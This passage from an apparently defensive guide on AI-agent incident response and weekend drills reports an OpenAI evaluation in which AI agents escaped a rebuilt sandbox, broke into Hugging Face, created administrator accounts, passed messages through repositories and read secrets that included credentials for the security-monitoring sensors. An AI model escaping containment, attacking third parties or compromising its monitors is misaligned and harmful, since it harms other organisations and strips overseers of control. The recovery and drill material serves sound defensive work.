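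Many organisations may have no shutdown mechanism to test. In a survey of 459 respondents for Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), 64% of organisations had AI in production but only 30% had formally deployed a way to shut it off. Kiteworks sells data-security products, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such gaps.

### OpenAI's alerts in June and July 2026

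OpenAI received three relevant alerts, including the port-sweep alert described earlier, before it contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face. All three came on a weekend, but OpenAI doesn't say whether this slowed its response.

| Alert | Response | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June: port sweeps | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | Gained lasting code execution in Artifactory on 29 June |
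| Sunday 5 July: Artifactory outage | Responders took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | Reached the internet again on 8 July |
| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 UTC: unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 | Read 956 stored secrets by 14:43 |

The 5 July response was quick and thorough in some ways. Responders removed the shared credential from new research workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed on 6 July, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed the next day. But about 35 hours after those failed attempts, agents got through and used a different flaw in Artifactory to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about but returned the agents to service in an environment they could still escape.

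By the time of the 19 July alert, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost a week, and agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the evaluation. In that time, the agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the retailer should also rehearse an incident in which it can't fully trust its own monitoring.

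Initial containment followed on 20 July. In the first hours of that day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that they had used to exchange messages. They later blocked the evaluation altogether. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with that family of internal models, but it found and shut down another version on 29 July, nine days after initial containment.

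OpenAI has since introduced the 30-minute rule described earlier. It now also pages people at any hour for the most severe alerts and lets them end an experiment. It is developing tools to stop every evaluation of a given type, and others to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. Its new response plan will specify which behaviours require escalation, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

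These changes address the delays on 27 June and 19 July, but several are unfinished and OpenAI has published no response times from drills. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. This is in addition to the 30-minute rule, which is already too slow for the retailer.

### Recovering from data theft

NIST describes recovery as restoring systems to normal operation, for example by rebuilding them or restoring clean backups. This works for deleted data, but nothing can undo the exposure of stolen data. Recovery from data theft therefore has six steps, which aim to limit further harm and make sure that the agent can work again without repeating the incident.

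1. **Revoke the tokens.** This includes every key and token that the agent held or read. In one OpenAI evaluation on 19 July, agents found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to create a new administrator token. Deleting the earlier agents' accounts would not have stopped them. Responders also had to replace the signing key.

2. **Stop related agents.** Other agents may use the same tool, key or instructions, and some may have been started by the compromised agent. The retailer needs a current list of these links before an incident, because compiling one during an export takes too long.

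3. **Establish which records left.** Responders should separate records that they know left from those that the agent only read. If the database log holds row counts but no customer numbers, the retailer may know that 54,000 of its 80,000 customers are affected without knowing which ones. It would then have to warn all 80,000. NIST also recommends checking systems that the intruder could have reached, not only known targets, since a superficial search can let an intrusion continue elsewhere.

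4. **Notify.** Laws and contracts determine who must hear about the theft and when. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator. The investigation may still be going on by then. Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after the attack's last action, while it was still assessing whether the intruders had reached any partner or customer data.

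5. **Restore altered or deleted data.** Responders should check the backup for signs of tampering before they use it, and check the restored data before anyone relies on it. NIST also asks them to weigh precision, such as whether to restore only the affected files or all of them.

6. **Return the agent to service under a checked rule.** The retailer repeats the export in a closed copy of its systems to confirm that the rule now fires in time. It also runs ordinary tasks to confirm that they don't trigger the rule, and leaves the days of the theft out of the agent's baseline. The agent can then return in stages, perhaps with a limit of 50 records per task for the first week.

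*Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2016) provides an example scenario and recovery metrics that a company can adapt. Useful metrics for the retailer would be the time until the last token stops working, the share of stolen records that responders identify, and the time until the agent is running again.

### A weekend drill with pass marks

*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes three activities that the retailer can combine. A test measures whether a system works, such as how long revocation takes. In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through their decisions, such as whom to notify. In a functional exercise, they carry out their duties in a simulated environment. The guide is 20 years old and doesn't mention AI agents, but it still makes sense to hold a tabletop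 exercise before a functional one, because it can reveal in an hour that nobody has the authority to suspend an agent.

The retailer's full drill is a functional exercise. It uses synthetic records in a closed copy of the live environment and follows the rules for red-team exercises. Staff know a drill will take place within three months, but only the control team knows the date. The agent in the drill has a daily limit of 6,000 records, and automatic suspension is off on Saturday so the control team can time the staff's response.

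| Time | What the control team does | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 10:00 | Exports 1,000 records a minute with a copied key | The alert pages the on-call analyst by 10:11 |
| 10:11 | Waits for an answer | The analyst or a deputy answers by 10:14 |
| When somebody revokes the key | Continues the export with a token issued at 10:00 | All reads stop by 10:20 |
| 10:30 | Withholds ten minutes of the proxy log | By 14:00, responders report the gap and a range that includes the true number of stolen records |
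| 11:00 | Makes the usual hosted model refuse to analyse the logs | Another approved model produces a correct timeline by 15:00 |
| 14:00 | Reveals that the thief also changed 1,200 delivery addresses | By 18:00, all 1,200 are correct and no genuine change is lost |
| Sunday, 11:00 | Turns automatic suspension on and starts an approved transfer that triggers it | The agent is working again by 11:30 and the transfer finishes without missing or duplicate records |
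| Monday, 09:00 | Asks to return Saturday's agent to service | Responders refuse until they have fixed the cause and the same export triggers the rule |

The formula sets the pass mark at 10:20 because a thief taking 1,000 records a minute reaches the accepted loss of 20,000 after 20 minutes. The agent exceeds its limit after six minutes and the log adds a five-minute delay, which leaves nine minutes for everything else.

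Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a token can keep working after someone revokes the key behind it. Suppose an agent starts exporting 1,000 records a minute at 10:00, using a token that expires at 11:00. An analyst revokes the key at 10:18, after 18,000 records have been exported, and considers the export contained. If the system still accepts the token, the agent can export another 42,000 records before it expires. Responders should therefore attempt a read with the old token and consider the export contained only when that read fails.

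If the reads stopped on time, the control team knows that exactly 20,000 records left. The proxy log is missing the entries from 10:05 to 10:15, when 10,000 of them left, so a responder who adds up only the logged transfers would report half the true loss. The correct answer is that between 10,000 and 20,000 records left, and that the retailer should treat all 20,000 customers as affected because the database log shows that the thief read their records.

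Hosted models refused Hugging Face's forensic requests, so it advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run on their own computers before an incident. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. In a drill of this scenario, the pass mark covers both the model's availability and the timeline it produces, because a model that runs but misses half the stolen keys would give responders false confidence.

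The newest backup dates from Saturday at noon, after the thief changed the addresses, so restoring it would not fix them. Friday night's backup is clean, but restoring the whole table from it would undo the updates that 300 customers have since made to their own addresses. Responders have to restore only the 1,200 altered addresses from Friday's backup, then compare both those and the 300 customer-updated addresses with the control team's list.

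A drill in which every alert is a real theft would teach staff to shut everything down, because that would always be the best response. The approved transfer on Sunday is a false alarm that tests whether they can recognise and undo a mistaken suspension. They fail if they restore the agent by disabling the rule, since that would leave the retailer unprotected against the next theft. NIST suggests deciding how long each containment measure should last, and a review deadline prevents a suspension from staying in place just because nobody is at work to review it.

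One drill tests each step only once. The page is easy to repeat, so the retailer can send one at a random hour each month and time the response. If the on-call analyst answers all 12 in a year within three minutes, the true share of pages answered that quickly could still be as low as 78%, by the same 95% bound as before. A missed page at 03:00 is more informative, because the retailer can find out whether the phone was silent, the rota was wrong or the analyst was asleep.

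NIST asks for a report after each incident that documents what happened, how staff responded and what they learned, and the same format suits a drill. Grance and colleagues recommend repeating exercises periodically and after changes to the organisation or its plans. They also cite a rule requiring US federal agencies to test their incident response at least once a year. The retailer shouldn't wait a year to repeat a failed step. If the token still worked after it was revoked on Saturday, staff can fix the problem and repeat the ten-minute test on Tuesday.
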